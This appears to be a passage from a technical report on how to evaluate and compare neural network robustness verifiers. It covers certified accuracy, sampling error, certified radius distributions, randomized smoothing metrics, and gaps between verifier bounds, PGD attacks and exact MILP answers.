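Here kPoly is another multi-neuron method, and OptC2V comes from the same paper as the FastC2V method described earlier.

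The last column gives the maximum certified accuracy any verifier could reach. On the ResNet, PRIMA and β-CROWN both reach this maximum, so their tie doesn't show that their bounds are equally tight. Even plain CROWN is within a point of it. On the 5×100 network, β-CROWN leads by almost 19 points but leaves 14% of the images undecided, so a tighter verifier could score higher.

A further comparison used the first 200 images and included SDP-FO, a verifier based on semidefinite programming. Its relaxation is usually tighter than a linear one but takes far longer to solve. Wang and colleagues ran no verifier on images that the network misclassified or that a 200-step attack could break, but they kept those images in the denominator. On the MNIST network in this comparison, 76.5% of the images survived the attack and β-CROWN verified 70.5% as robust. Dividing by only the surviving images would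 have given 92%.

The β-CROWN paper copied SDP-FO's results from the SDP-FO paper because running SDP-FO on all 200 images would have taken about 5,400 GPU-hours. Those results can't all come from the same 200 images, since each image out of 200 counts for half a percentage point and SDP-FO's score on the MNIST network is 43.4%. All seven of its scores are multiples of 0.2, which would fit a test set of 500. β-CROWN's lead on the MNIST network, 70.5% to 43.4%, is too large for a different choice of images to explain. But on one of the CIFAR-10 networks it leads by only 41.5% to 39.6%, so the choice of images could matter there.

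They also compared the bounds directly, which avoids this problem. For 100 random images on each of two networks, they plotted the lower bounds from β-CROWN and SDP-FO against the margin an attack reached. β-CROWN's bound was tighter on every image. The plots cover only the margin over the runner-up class, but they are better evidence about tightness than the percentages because they compare bounds on identical problems.

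### Sampling error and paired comparisons

If the test images are a random sample and the verifier could prove a share p of all such images, the standard error of the measured certified accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

for n images. Near 50%, this comes to 5 percentage points for 100 images and 1.6 points for 1,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a score of 50% on 100 images is compatible with a true value anywhere from 40% to 60%. (There is no sampling error if the question is only which verifier proves more of a fixed list of cases. It arises once someone generalises to other images.)

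When two verifiers use separate samples, the standard error of the difference is larger by a factor of √2, or about 7 points for 100 images each. Using the same images for both usually makes the comparison much sharper, because the images that both verifiers prove, or that both fail on, cancel out. Let b be the number of images that only A proves and c the number that only B proves. Then

difference = (b − c) / n, with standard error √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

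Suppose A proves 52 of 100 images and B proves 46. If A proves everything B does and six more, then b, the number only A proves, is 6, and c, the number only B proves, is 0. The standard error of the difference is 2.4 points. But if A alone proves 20 images and B alone proves 14, the totals are the same and the standard error is 5.8 points. Under McNemar's test, which treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 0 has a probability of about 3%, and one at least as uneven as 20 to 14 has a probability of about 39%. The same two percentages can therefore be fair evidence for A or almost none, and a reader needs b and c to tell which.

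If A dominates B by construction, c must be zero, and the test adds no information about which is tighter. The data then show only how often the difference matters.

The mix of images matters as well as their number. Bosman, Münz and colleagues (2024) found that robustness usually differs significantly between classes on digit classifiers. A small sample with too many easily defended digits can therefore raise every verifier's score and hide a difference between verifiers that appears mainly on the other digits.

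Testing on more images does not reduce the variation between networks. Le and Cao trained ten classifiers that differ only in their random seed. The standard deviation of their ordinary accuracy is 0.057 points, but at a radius of 0.007 the standard deviation of their certified accuracy is 28.9 points. Every network was tested on the same 100 images, so the choice of images can't explain this variation. The variation was largest where mean certified accuracy was near 50%, which is often where comparing verifiers is most informative.

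In a survey of 11 papers on certified robustness, none gave confidence intervals, and the largest improvement in any of them was 9.85 points. The lack of intervals is mainly a problem for claims about training methods, since a lucky seed could produce a gain of that size. It matters less when comparing two verifiers on the same trained network, because the seed is the same for both. Even so, a gap between them on one network may not hold for another seed, so it is better to compare them on several networks trained with different seeds.

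### Certified radius

Certified accuracy is measured over many inputs at a fixed radius. One can also measure the certified radius r of a single input, which is the largest radius at which the proof succeeds. The critical radius ε* is the largest radius at which the input is actually robust. For a sound verifier, r ≤ ε*, and the gap can be large, according to measurements from 2019. In the running example, the critical radius is 1, and the certified radius is 0.5 with intervals and 1 with the triangle relaxation (strictly, the proofs succeed just below these values).

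Wu and colleagues call the certified radius the "certified lower bound" and use it to measure both a network's robustness and a verifier's precision. A larger radius is therefore evidence of a tighter verifier only if the network and the input stay the same.

The usual way to find r is a binary search. It starts with one radius at which the proof succeeds and a larger one at which it fails, then tries the midpoint. The midpoint replaces the smaller radius if the proof succeeds there, or the larger one if it fails. Each step halves the remaining range, so eight steps are enough for 200 candidate radii if every attempt gives an answer.

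The spacing of the candidates limits the precision of the search. If they are 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and so on, certified radii of 0.0031 and 0.0049 are both rounded down to 0.003, while radii of 0.0049 and 0.0051, which are much closer together, become 0.003 and 0.005. On fragile networks, where many radii are only a few steps long, this rounding can hide or exaggerate a difference between verifiers.

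Binary search also assumes that proofs get harder as the radius grows. Robustness itself behaves this way, because a smaller box lies inside a larger one. A particular verifier's success need not. Consider the margin

m(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(0.2 − ReLU(x − 0.1)), for x between −ε and ε.

It never falls below 0.1, so the network is robust at every radius. For ε above 0.1, CROWN computes that the outer ReLU's input lies between 0.3 − ε and 0.2. When ε is below 0.5, its default rule bounds that ReLU from below by the line z, which gives L = 0.4 − ε. Above 0.5, the negative part of the range is longer than the positive part, so the rule switches to the line 0 and L jumps to 0.1. CROWN therefore proves robustness at radii below 0.4, fails between 0.4 and 0.5, and succeeds again at every radius above 0.5.

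A binary search between 0 and 0.9 would test 0.45, fail, and converge to 0.4. A search between 0 and 1.2 would test 0.6, succeed, and move up towards 1.2. Both results are sound, but they differ because of the starting range. Testing a few radii above the first failure is a way to check for this that takes little compute.

### When the larger radius has the looser bound

The certified radius is the point where L crosses zero, so it contains no information about how tight the bound is at smaller radii. Suppose that for some input, verifier A returns 1 − ε − 4ε² and verifier B returns 1 − 2ε:

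| Radius ε | L from A | L from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | −0.04 | 0.20 |

A is tighter at every radius below 0.25, but it certifies only up to 0.39, and B certifies up to 0.5. Someone who cares about changes of up to 0.1 would get a better bound from A, though a comparison of radii favours B. (Certified accuracy at 0.1 would show a tie on this input.)

Which verifier certifies the larger radius can also depend on the input's clean margin. Suppose a second input has a clean margin of 0.15 instead of 1, and the bounds loosen with ε in the same way as before. A then certifies up to 0.105 and B only up to 0.075. With these formulas, A has the larger radius on every input whose clean margin is below 0.5, and B on every input above that. Which verifier has the larger average radius then depends on how many inputs in the test set have small clean margins.

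### Robustness distributions

One response is to report the radius of every input. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) argue for this over using a single fixed radius. Someone has to choose the fixed radius in advance, often without knowing what size of change matters. The resulting percentage doesn't show how much change each input tolerates, so two networks can have the same percentage even if one's inputs barely pass the threshold and the other's pass it easily.

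They estimated critical radii for 12 digit classifiers, using the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and keeping those that each network classified correctly. The ranking of the networks depended on the fixed radius. At 0.012, a common radius in the literature, 100% of the retained training images were robust on *net* and 93% on *relu_4_1024*. At 0.04 the order reversed, with 49% for *net* and 66% for *relu_4_1024*. This example compares networks, but a comparison of verifiers can reverse in the same way if their bounds loosen at different rates as the radius grows.

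Measuring a radius takes many more runs than checking one fixed value. Bosman and colleagues searched over 200 candidate radii from 0.001 to 0.399, with a limit of one hour of processor time for each attempt. To save time, they used k-binary search, which tries k radii at once and divides the remaining range into k + 1 parts. When an attempt produces a proof, the program can stop any attempts still running at smaller radii, and when it finds a counterexample, the program can stop those at larger radii.

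Their averages for one training image on one network were:

| Attempts at once (k) | Attempts needed | Processor time (hours) | Elapsed time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 28.5 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 22.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

Running two attempts at once cut the elapsed time by about 30% and used about 25% more processor time. Running eight at once gave the shortest wait but used 2.7 times as much processor time as an ordinary search. All the settings found the same radii. Even the ordinary search needed more than the theoretical maximum of eight attempts, because some attempts ran out of time or memory and gave no answer. At k = 2, the 1,147 searches on training images took roughly 4,000 processor-hours in total, even though the networks are small.

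If the radii followed a known type of distribution, a smaller sample would be enough to estimate it. For 11 of the 12 networks, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. This is encouraging but fairly weak support, because with about 100 inputs per network the test can easily miss a moderate departure from log-normal. It is even less likely to detect one if the distribution's parameters are estimated from the same data.

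The pattern also did not hold reliably for networks trained on adversarial examples. Bosman and colleagues retrained two of the digit classifiers with two such methods, and all four retrained versions failed the test on test images. For one traffic-sign classifier, however, only the normally trained version failed. It is therefore worth checking the log-normal fit for each network before relying on it.

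### Unfinished searches

When a verifier runs out of time between the largest radius it has proved and the smallest one with a counterexample, the critical radius could be anywhere in between. Bosman and colleagues record the lower end, which is safe but may be much too low. They call the distance between the two ends the verification gap. For the original 12 networks, failed attempts left 61 of the 2,301 searches with a gap wider than the spacing of the radii. Harder networks were much worse:

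| Network and training | Searches with a failed attempt inside the gap | Inputs with no answer at any radius | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST *nn*, normal | 4.9% | 0% | 0.002 |
| MNIST *relu_4_1024*, normal | 19.4% | 0% | 0.003 |
| MNIST *convMedG*, adversarial | 100% | 0% | 0.036 |
| Traffic signs *7_1024*, adversarial | 84.6% | 0% | 0.029 |
| CIFAR-10 *7_1024*, adversarial | 29.8% | 61.7% | 0.023 |

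The candidate radii for MNIST were 0.002 apart, so a mean gap of 0.002 is the best the search could achieve and a gap of 0.036 is 18 steps wide. For the other datasets, the radii were about 0.004 apart. The CIFAR-10 gap is smaller than the traffic-sign gap, but it covers only inputs with at least one answer, fewer than 40% of the total, and leaving out the rest favours easy inputs.

These failures affect what the distribution measures. Given unlimited time and exact arithmetic, every complete verifier would find the same critical radii, however loose its bounds, and the curve would describe only the network. In practice, complete verifiers produce different curves because some searches don't finish. An incomplete verifier's curve of certified radii always depends on both the network and the tightness of the bounds. Bosman and colleagues plot the proved radii and the counterexample radii as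 two curves, and the gap between them shows how uncertain the critical radii are. If another verifier's curve lies between those two, we can't tell from the data whether it falls short of the critical radii.

### Mean, median and the whole curve

Most papers that measure certified radius report its mean. Suppose verifier A certifies radii of 0.01 on four inputs and 0.21 on a fifth, and verifier B certifies 0.04 on all five. A has the larger mean, 0.05 versus 0.04, only because of the fifth input. B has the larger median, 0.04 versus 0.01, and proves more inputs robust at any radius above 0.01 and up to 0.04.

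Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues (2025) object in *Robustness Margin* that outliers or a wide spread can make the mean a poor guide to any individual input. They propose a low quantile instead. At the 5% quantile, their robustness margin is the radius that 95% of correctly classified inputs tolerate. This suits safety questions better than a median, which can be large even if 40% of the inputs are extremely fragile.

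Estimating a low quantile takes many inputs, though, because it depends on the few smallest radii. With 100 inputs, their general method gives a 95% confidence interval for the 5% quantile that runs from the second-smallest radius to the eleventh-smallest. In tests on three digit classifiers, telling a more robust network from a less robust one took about 200 inputs with this method and about 100 with one that assumes a log-normal distribution. Comparing verifiers may take a different number. Running them on the same inputs helps, but the differences between them may be smaller.

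The full curve contains all of these summaries. If misclassified inputs have radius zero and proofs get harder as ε grows, certified accuracy at ε is the height of the curve at ε, and the mean certified radius is the area under it:

mean r = ∫ (certified accuracy at ε) dε, from 0 upwards.

The mean gives the same weight to every radius, including radii so large that the correct label might no longer apply. If one verifier's curve is above another's everywhere, its mean, median and every other quantile are higher. If the curves cross, the ranking can depend on which summary is used. Bosman and colleagues found such a crossing between two of their networks, where *relu_4_1024* was more robust below 0.06 and the other from 0.08 upwards.

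Certified accuracy curves don't show which radius belongs to which input, so two verifiers could have identical curves even if each is much tighter than the other on half of the inputs. A scatter plot with one point per input and one verifier's radius on each axis would show these differences.

### The criticism of average certified radius

The sharpest published criticism of averaging comes from work on randomized smoothing, a different way to certify a classifier. Smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If the network chooses that class with probability p under normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the certified radius, measured as straight-line distance, is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Because p is estimated from samples, the guarantee holds only with a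 chosen level of confidence.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, show that a useless classifier can do well on this average. A classifier that always returns the same class has p = 1 on every input, so its certified radius grows without limit as the number of noise samples increases. They compare it with a classifier that has p = 0.9 for the correct class on every input, on a task with two equally common classes:

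| Noise samples | Average radius, always the same class | Average radius, p = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The constant classifier is wrong on half of the inputs, but it wins at 50 samples, loses at 100 and wins again at 200.

Even with a fixed number of samples, the average radius gives heavy weight to progress on easy inputs. At 100,000 samples and σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7 to the radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. To show that this matters in practice, Sun and colleagues deliberately trained a photograph classifier to neglect hard inputs. With σ = 0.5, its average radius was 0.760, against 0.562 for a standard method and 0.757 for the best earlier one. Its accuracy at radius zero was 59.3%, compared with 68.7% for the standard method, but its certified accuracy at a radius of 1.75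 was 23.0%, compared with 4.8%. They recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii or, if the number of samples varies, the full distribution of p.

Only part of this applies to the deterministic verifiers in the rest of this report. A constant network is robust at every radius, so they would also give it a huge average radius. This is a good reason not to rank networks by average radius alone, but it doesn't distort a comparison of two verifiers on the same network. The extreme reward for easy inputs doesn't carry over, because it comes from the steepness of Φ⁻¹ near p = 1, and deterministic verifiers don't use Φ⁻¹ to compute the radius.

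A milder version of that bias remains. If a verifier increases every certified radius by 10%, an input with radius 0.2 raises the average 20 times as much as an input with radius 0.01. Averaging the per-input ratios between two verifiers' radii would weight these inputs equally, provided no radius is zero. The time limit also affects the results, much as the number of noise samples does, since a complete verifier may certify larger radii when it has more time, and this can change the ranking of two verifiers.

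## Measuring the gap to attacks and exact answers

Comparing two verifiers' bounds shows which is tighter, but not how much looseness is left in the better one. That takes the true minimum margin m*, or something close to it. An attack gives a value on the other side of m*. The margin at any input in the box is at least m*, so the lowest margin an attack has found, U, can't be below it. With the verifier's lower bound, this gives

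L ≤ m* ≤ U.

The visible gap splits into two parts:

U − L = (m* − L) + (U − m*).

Here m* − L is the verifier's looseness, and U − m* is the amount by which the attack missed the minimum. In the network with margin 1 − |x|, at a radius of 0.6, m* is 0.4 and IBP gives L = −0.2. An attack that stops at x = 0.5 gives U = 0.5, so the gap U − L is 0.7, of which 0.6 is looseness and 0.1 comes from the attack stopping early. An attack that continued to x = 0.6 would shrink the gap to 0.6 without any change to the verifier.

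If two verifiers use the same attack result, U cancels out of the difference between their gaps, but not out of percentages. Suppose a new verifier raises the lower bound from L_A to L_B. Then

share of the visible gap closed = (L_B − L_A) / (U − L_A),

share of the looseness removed = (L_B − L_A) / (m* − L_A).

Because U is at least m*, the share of the gap closed is never larger than the share of the looseness removed. In the example, raising L from −0.2 to 0.2 closes 57% of the gap but removes 67% of the looseness. A weak attack therefore makes verification progress look smaller than it is.

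### The bracket for shares of test inputs

The same reasoning works for counts of inputs. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, let β be the share of test inputs for which a property really holds. Their verification bound is the share for which the verifier proves it, and their adversarial bound is the share for which an attack finds no counterexample. Then

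verification bound ≤ β ≤ adversarial bound.

The difference between the two bounds is the share of inputs that are neither proved robust nor successfully attacked. The verifier's shortfall, β minus the verification bound, is at most this difference. Qin and colleagues use the difference to measure tightness because β is too hard to compute. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) does much the same. It approximates the exact error with an attack and attributes the remaining gap to inputs that neither the attack nor the verifier settles.

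If the gap is narrow, both bounds must be close to β. For a photograph classifier whose mistakes had to stay within similar categories, the gap was below 0.9 percentage points at every radius up to 6/255. A wide gap is harder to interpret. For a system that adds two handwritten digits, the gap was below 1.5 percentage points at radii up to 2/255 but about 13 points at 6/255. Qin and colleagues suspect that the relaxation loosens because it has to multiply probabilities. This is plausible, but an attack that becomes less effective at larger radii would also widen the gap.

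They could check this on a third problem, a network that predicts the motion of a pendulum and should never predict a gain in energy. The pendulum's state has only three dimensions, so they tested a grid of more than 239,000 points. At a radius of 0.02, they found no violation on the grid for 73.98% of the test inputs, and the verifier proved the property for 70.00%. The gap widened to 22.05 percentage points at a radius of 0.06. Another passage gives the verified share at 0.06 as 64.16%, which would put the grid's share at 86.21%. For the same network and inputs, that share can't be higher than at the smaller radius, so one of these figures is probably wrong or comes from a different setting. Strictly, a grid is also an attack, because it can miss a violation between its points, but a fine grid in three dimensions is unlikely to miss one.

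### Gradient attacks and random sampling

The usual source of U is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the box, repeatedly steps in a direction that lowers the margin, and moves back into the box whenever a step leaves it. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so even an attack with hundreds of steps and several restarts is usually quick compared with exact verification. PGD can stop above m* but never below it, and when it stops above, the measured gap overstates the verifier's looseness.

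The size of this error varies a lot between networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, compared PGD with exact answers on four digit classifiers. All four had the same architecture, but each was trained to resist changes up to a different radius. The adversarial error is the share of test images that are misclassified or can be made so within the radius:

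| Radius ε | Ordinary test error | Adversarial error found by PGD | Exact adversarial error | Breakable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column is calculated from the others and excludes images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. At a radius of 0.4, the attack failed on nearly half of the images that could be successfully attacked. Treating PGD as exact would therefore attribute to the verifier almost 10 percentage points of error that no verifier could remove.

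PGD finds a counterexample only if the downhill path from its starting point leads to one. Tjeng and colleagues expected this to be less likely when the nearest counterexample is close to the edge of the box, and they tested this with a single random start per image. PGD almost always succeeded when an image's critical radius was small, and its success rate fell sharply as the critical radius approached ε. They point out that a network could be trained to have most of its counterexamples just inside ε, so that it looks robust when tested with PGD but isn't. More restarts would help, but the gap to an attack is least reliable on networks like these.

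Random sampling costs one forward pass per point and errs in the same direction, usually by much more. Consider a margin equal to 1 minus the average change over 784 pixels, where each pixel may change by up to ε. The true minimum is 1 − ε, when every pixel rises by ε. In a random sample the rises and falls mostly cancel, and the average has a standard deviation of only

ε / √(3 × 784) ≈ 0.02ε.

The best of 800 samples typically reaches about 1 − 0.07ε, which is 7% of the way to the minimum. A single signed-gradient step reaches the minimum. Sampling is a reasonable reference for networks with a few inputs but a very poor one for networks that take images as input.

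### Finished and unfinished MILP runs

A MILP solver that runs to completion returns the exact answer, up to small numerical tolerances. It can either decide whether a counterexample exists at a fixed radius or find the smallest input change that produces one, whose size is the critical radius.

The cost depends less on the size of the network than on how many neurons are unstable. On Tjeng and colleagues' machine with eight processors, some averages per image at a radius of 0.1 were:

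| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | to have good LP bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional | to have good LP bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| One layer of 500 | to have good semidefinite bounds | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The solver settled every test image for the first of these networks in about ten hours. For the 500-neuron network, it reached the 1,200-second time limit on 16% of the images.

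This creates a selection problem. Exact answers are easiest to get for networks with few unstable neurons, and relaxations lose accuracy only at unstable neurons. A set of test cases chosen because MILP can finish them will therefore tend to make incomplete verifiers look tighter than they are elsewhere. (Test cases whose answers are known by construction are one way around this.)

If the solver stops before it finishes, it still gives a range for m*, with a proved bound at one end and the value at the best input found so far at the other. Over a test set, the fraction of images with known counterexamples is a lower bound on the adversarial error, and the fraction not yet proved robust is an upper bound. When m* is known only as a range, the looseness of another verifier measured against it is also known only as a range.

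That range reflects the solver as much as the network. Tjeng and colleagues ran the first network in the table with three solvers:

| Method | Adversarial error, lower end | Adversarial error, upper end | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi (commercial) | 4.38% | 4.38% | 3.5 s |
| Cbc (open source) | 4.30% | 4.82% | 18.9 s |
| GLPK (open source) | 3.50% | 7.30% | 35.8 s |
| PGD and an earlier incomplete verifier | 4.11% | 5.82% | – |

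With GLPK, the "exact" method gives a wider range for m* than PGD and an incomplete verifier do together. The best reference therefore usually combines the highest lower bound on m* from any sound verifier with the lowest margin from any attack or solver.

### The convex relaxation barrier study

The largest study of this kind, by Salman and colleagues, took more than 22 CPU-years. Many verifiers relax each activation separately, and Salman and colleagues investigated how much a better relaxation of that kind could still help. They first proved that, for ReLU networks, no method in this family can beat the most thorough LP relaxation described earlier. This limit applies both to methods that solve the relaxed problem directly and to those that solve its dual, an equivalent problem that approaches the same value from below.

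They then computed the limit itself and compared three verifiers:

- LP-GREEDY is a fast dual method, closely related to CROWN, that solves no linear programs.
- LP-LAST takes its intermediate bounds from LP-GREEDY and solves linear programs only for the final margins.
- LP-ALL solves linear programs for every hidden neuron as well, which reaches the limit.

LP-ALL requires a lot of computation because the number of linear programs it solves grows with the number of neurons. Ten images on a network with 10,000 neurons require roughly 100,000 programs, which would take about 11 days at ten seconds each. The whole study required around 100 million, which Salman and colleagues ran on a cluster of 1,000 nodes, each with two virtual processors.

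Their first experiment bounded the adversarial error of digit classifiers over the MNIST test set. PGD and MILP supplied the lower ends, and MILP, LP-ALL and LP-GREEDY the upper ends. The MILP solver had an hour per problem. These rows are for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained in different ways:

| Training | Radius | PGD | MILP | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
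| Adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Normal | 0.05 | 53.37% | 53.37% to 94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| Good LP bounds | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Good LP bounds | 0.2 | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
| Good LP bounds | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |
| Good LP bounds | 0.4 | 81.85% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 87.89% |

For the adversarially trained network (ADV-MLP-B in the paper), LP-GREEDY gives an upper bound of 71.34% on the error and PGD gives a lower bound of 15.86%, a gap of 55.48 points. LP-ALL lowers the upper bound to 61.59%, which removes 9.75 points, or 18%, of the gap. The exact error is unknown because some MILP runs didn't finish, but it lies between 16.25% and 34.37%, so LP-ALL's bound is between 27.22 and 45.34 points too high. A better attack could not have closed most of the remaining 45.73-point gap between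 LP-ALL and PGD, because at least 27.22 points of it come from LP-ALL's looseness. This supports the paper's main conclusion that even the best relaxation in the family leaves a large gap.

An unfinished reference may do little to narrow the estimate of a bound's looseness. For the normally trained network, the MILP range is still more than 40 points wide after up to an hour per problem, so LP-ALL's looseness could be anything from 3.91 to 44.58 points.

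For the network trained to have good LP bounds (LPD-MLP-B), MILP finished on every image. At a radius of 0.1 the exact error is 14.45%. The gap between LP-GREEDY and PGD is 4.93 points, of which 14.45 − 13.39 = 1.06 is the attack's failure and 3.87 is looseness. With exact answers, both of the percentages defined earlier can be worked out for this type of training:

| Radius | Share of the gap to PGD closed by LP-ALL | Share of LP-GREEDY's looseness removed by LP-ALL |
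|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 53% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 71% | 90% |

At a radius of 0.3, LP-ALL is 2.88 points from PGD but only 0.32 points from the exact answer, so measuring against PGD alone would make it look nine times looser than it is. The barrier therefore hardly limits tightness on these networks at the larger radii. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that the relative improvement is much larger here, but they give it less weight because the networks are poor classifiers, with ordinary test errors of 39% at 0.3 and 68% at 0.4. Poor accuracy is a fair reason to consider the result less useful, but it does not affect how tight the bounds are.

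Another row shows that the limit applies only to this family of methods. The network in that row, ADV-MLP-A, has the same test error, PGD and MILP figures as the 500-neuron network that Tjeng and colleagues describe as trained for semidefinite bounds, so the two papers appear to label one network differently. LP-ALL's upper end for it is 60.14%, compared with 30.81% for MILP and 34.77% for an earlier semidefinite verifier, which does not relax each activation separately. Tjeng and colleagues report that the semidefinite verifier also proved 372 images robust on which MILP ran out of time. With 10,000 test images, counting those proofs would lower the upper end to about 27.1% and raise the smallest possible looseness of LP-ALL from 29.3 to 33.1 points.

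### Gaps between radii

The second experiment measured radii instead of errors. A successful attack adds an upper limit to the earlier inequality between the certified and critical radius:

certified radius ≤ critical radius ≤ attack radius.

Salman and colleagues searched for both limits on ten MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images for each of a wide range of networks. They report the percentage gap

(ε_PGD − ε_LP) / ε_PGD × 100,

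where a gap of 50% means that the attack radius is twice the certified one, and a gap of 80% that it is five times as large. Some mean radii for MNIST were:

| Network | Training | LP-GREEDY | LP-ALL | PGD | PGD ÷ LP-ALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | normal | 0.0150 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 | 2.8 |
| Small convolutional | adversarial examples | 0.0734 | 0.0859 | 0.1552 | 1.8 |
| Small convolutional | good LP bounds | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 | 1.4 |
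| Nine layers of 500 | adversarial examples | 0.0208 | 0.0285 | 0.1295 | 4.5 |

According to the paper's summary, PGD's radii were 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii on MNIST for networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, and 1.5 to 2 times on CIFAR-10. Training for good LP bounds shrank the gap on MNIST but not consistently on CIFAR-10. On the small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, LP-ALL's median gap was 43% after training for good LP bounds and 25% after adversarial training.

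The small differences between LP-GREEDY and LP-ALL are less reliable than the large gaps to PGD. To save time, Salman and colleagues searched for LP-LAST's and LP-ALL's radii only to within 5% of LP-GREEDY's radius. Several of the reported gains, including the one from 0.1532 to 0.1608, are almost exactly 5%, so they may reflect a single step of the search. On one untrained network, LP-LAST's mean radius was about 5% below LP-GREEDY's, although LP-LAST's bounds are never looser. An error of this size can't explain a gap of a factor of two or more, but it limits what can be concluded about the smaller gains from ten images.

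A stronger objection is that PGD's radii may be too large, so part of the factor of 1.5 to 5 may come from the attack's weakness. Tjeng and colleagues avoided this problem by using exact radii. On small normally trained digit classifiers, they computed the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong class, averaged it over 100 images, and compared it with the lower bounds from several incomplete verifiers. When they measured each change by the most it altered any pixel, the best certified value was less than half the exact one, and the gap was wider for deeper networks. These verifiers might therefore prove a network robust only up to 0.05 when it is actually robust up to 0.1.

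*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) ran a pool of attacks on small networks and compared the distance to the nearest counterexample found with the exact minimum distance from MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' MILP tool. The pool's distance was on average 4.09% (±2.02) too large on MNIST and 2.21% (±1.16) too large on CIFAR-10. If PGD had been as accurate in the barrier study, correcting for its error would have lowered a factor of 2.8 only to about 2.7. This is an extrapolation, because a pool should do better than one attack, and exact distances are available only for networks that MILP can handle.

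The average error of 4% and PGD's 43% miss rate on breakable images at a radius of 0.4 come from different networks and attacks, but a small error in distance can also affect the two measures differently. Suppose an image has a critical radius of 0.39 and the attack finds a counterexample at 0.405. The distance is less than 4% too large, yet at a fixed radius of 0.4 the attack misses the image. If training has pushed many critical radii to just below ε, small errors in distance can make the attack miss many images. Attack radii are therefore often a better reference than the share of images that survive an attack at one radius.

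*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* also found a strong linear relationship between the attacks' distances and the exact ones that could be used to correct the overestimate. A corrected distance may be closer to the exact one, but it is no longer a guaranteed upper limit. The paper collects the counterexamples from the attacks and MIPVerify in a dataset, UG100, so that new attacks can be compared with the exact optimum.

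*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) relies on the same inequality. It uses attacks that search directly for the smallest successful change, and notes that each returns an upper limit on the true distance. The smallest result from several attacks is also a valid upper limit, so adding an attack can narrow the bracket but never invalidate it.

### The ratio to a sampled output range

For networks that predict quantities instead of classes, *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* defines the size of a set of outputs as the sum of its widths over all outputs, and measures tightness by

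ratio = size of the computed enclosure / size of the exact output set.

For a single output, this ratio is 1 plus the relative overestimate defined earlier, so a ratio of 1 means no overestimate. The exact output set is usually unknown, so the paper estimates it from about 800 random inputs per input set, plus the corners of the box (only the lowest and highest corners if the network has more than 12 inputs). Sampled ranges are usually too narrow, so the ratio tends to overstate how loose the bounds are.

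On an eight-layer network with one input, the mean ratios were 1.002 for α-CROWN (a version of CROWN that optimises its lower lines), 1.05 for IBP, 1.26 for CROWN and 1.44 for zonotopes, another kind of set that a verifier can pass through the network. The true range lies between the sampled range and the α-CROWN enclosure. These differ by 0.2% on average, so both are on average within 0.2% of the true range, and the other ratios on this network have almost no sampling error.

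This check matters more when the network has many inputs. In the paper's test with 100 inputs, zonotope propagation had a ratio of 360 on an ordinary network. Sampling can inflate such a ratio. For example, if an output is the average of 100 inputs, half of them negated, the lowest and highest corners both give zero, and 800 random samples cover less than a fifth of the true range. Even a perfect verifier would then get a ratio of more than 5. An error of that size would explain little of a ratio of 360, but it would hide the difference between 1.1 and 1.3.

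The paper averages the enclosure sizes and the sampled sizes over all input sets before dividing, so that sets with very small output ranges don't dominate. Suppose one input set has a true size of 1 and an enclosure of 1.1, and another has a true size of 0.01 and an enclosure of 0.05:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the two ratios, (1.1 + 5) / 2 | 3.05 |
| Ratio of the averages, 0.575 / 0.505 | 1.14 |

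An absolute error of 0.04 on a nearly constant output makes the average of the ratios large. The ratio of the averages has the opposite weakness, since it would barely change if the verifier were five times too loose on every small set.

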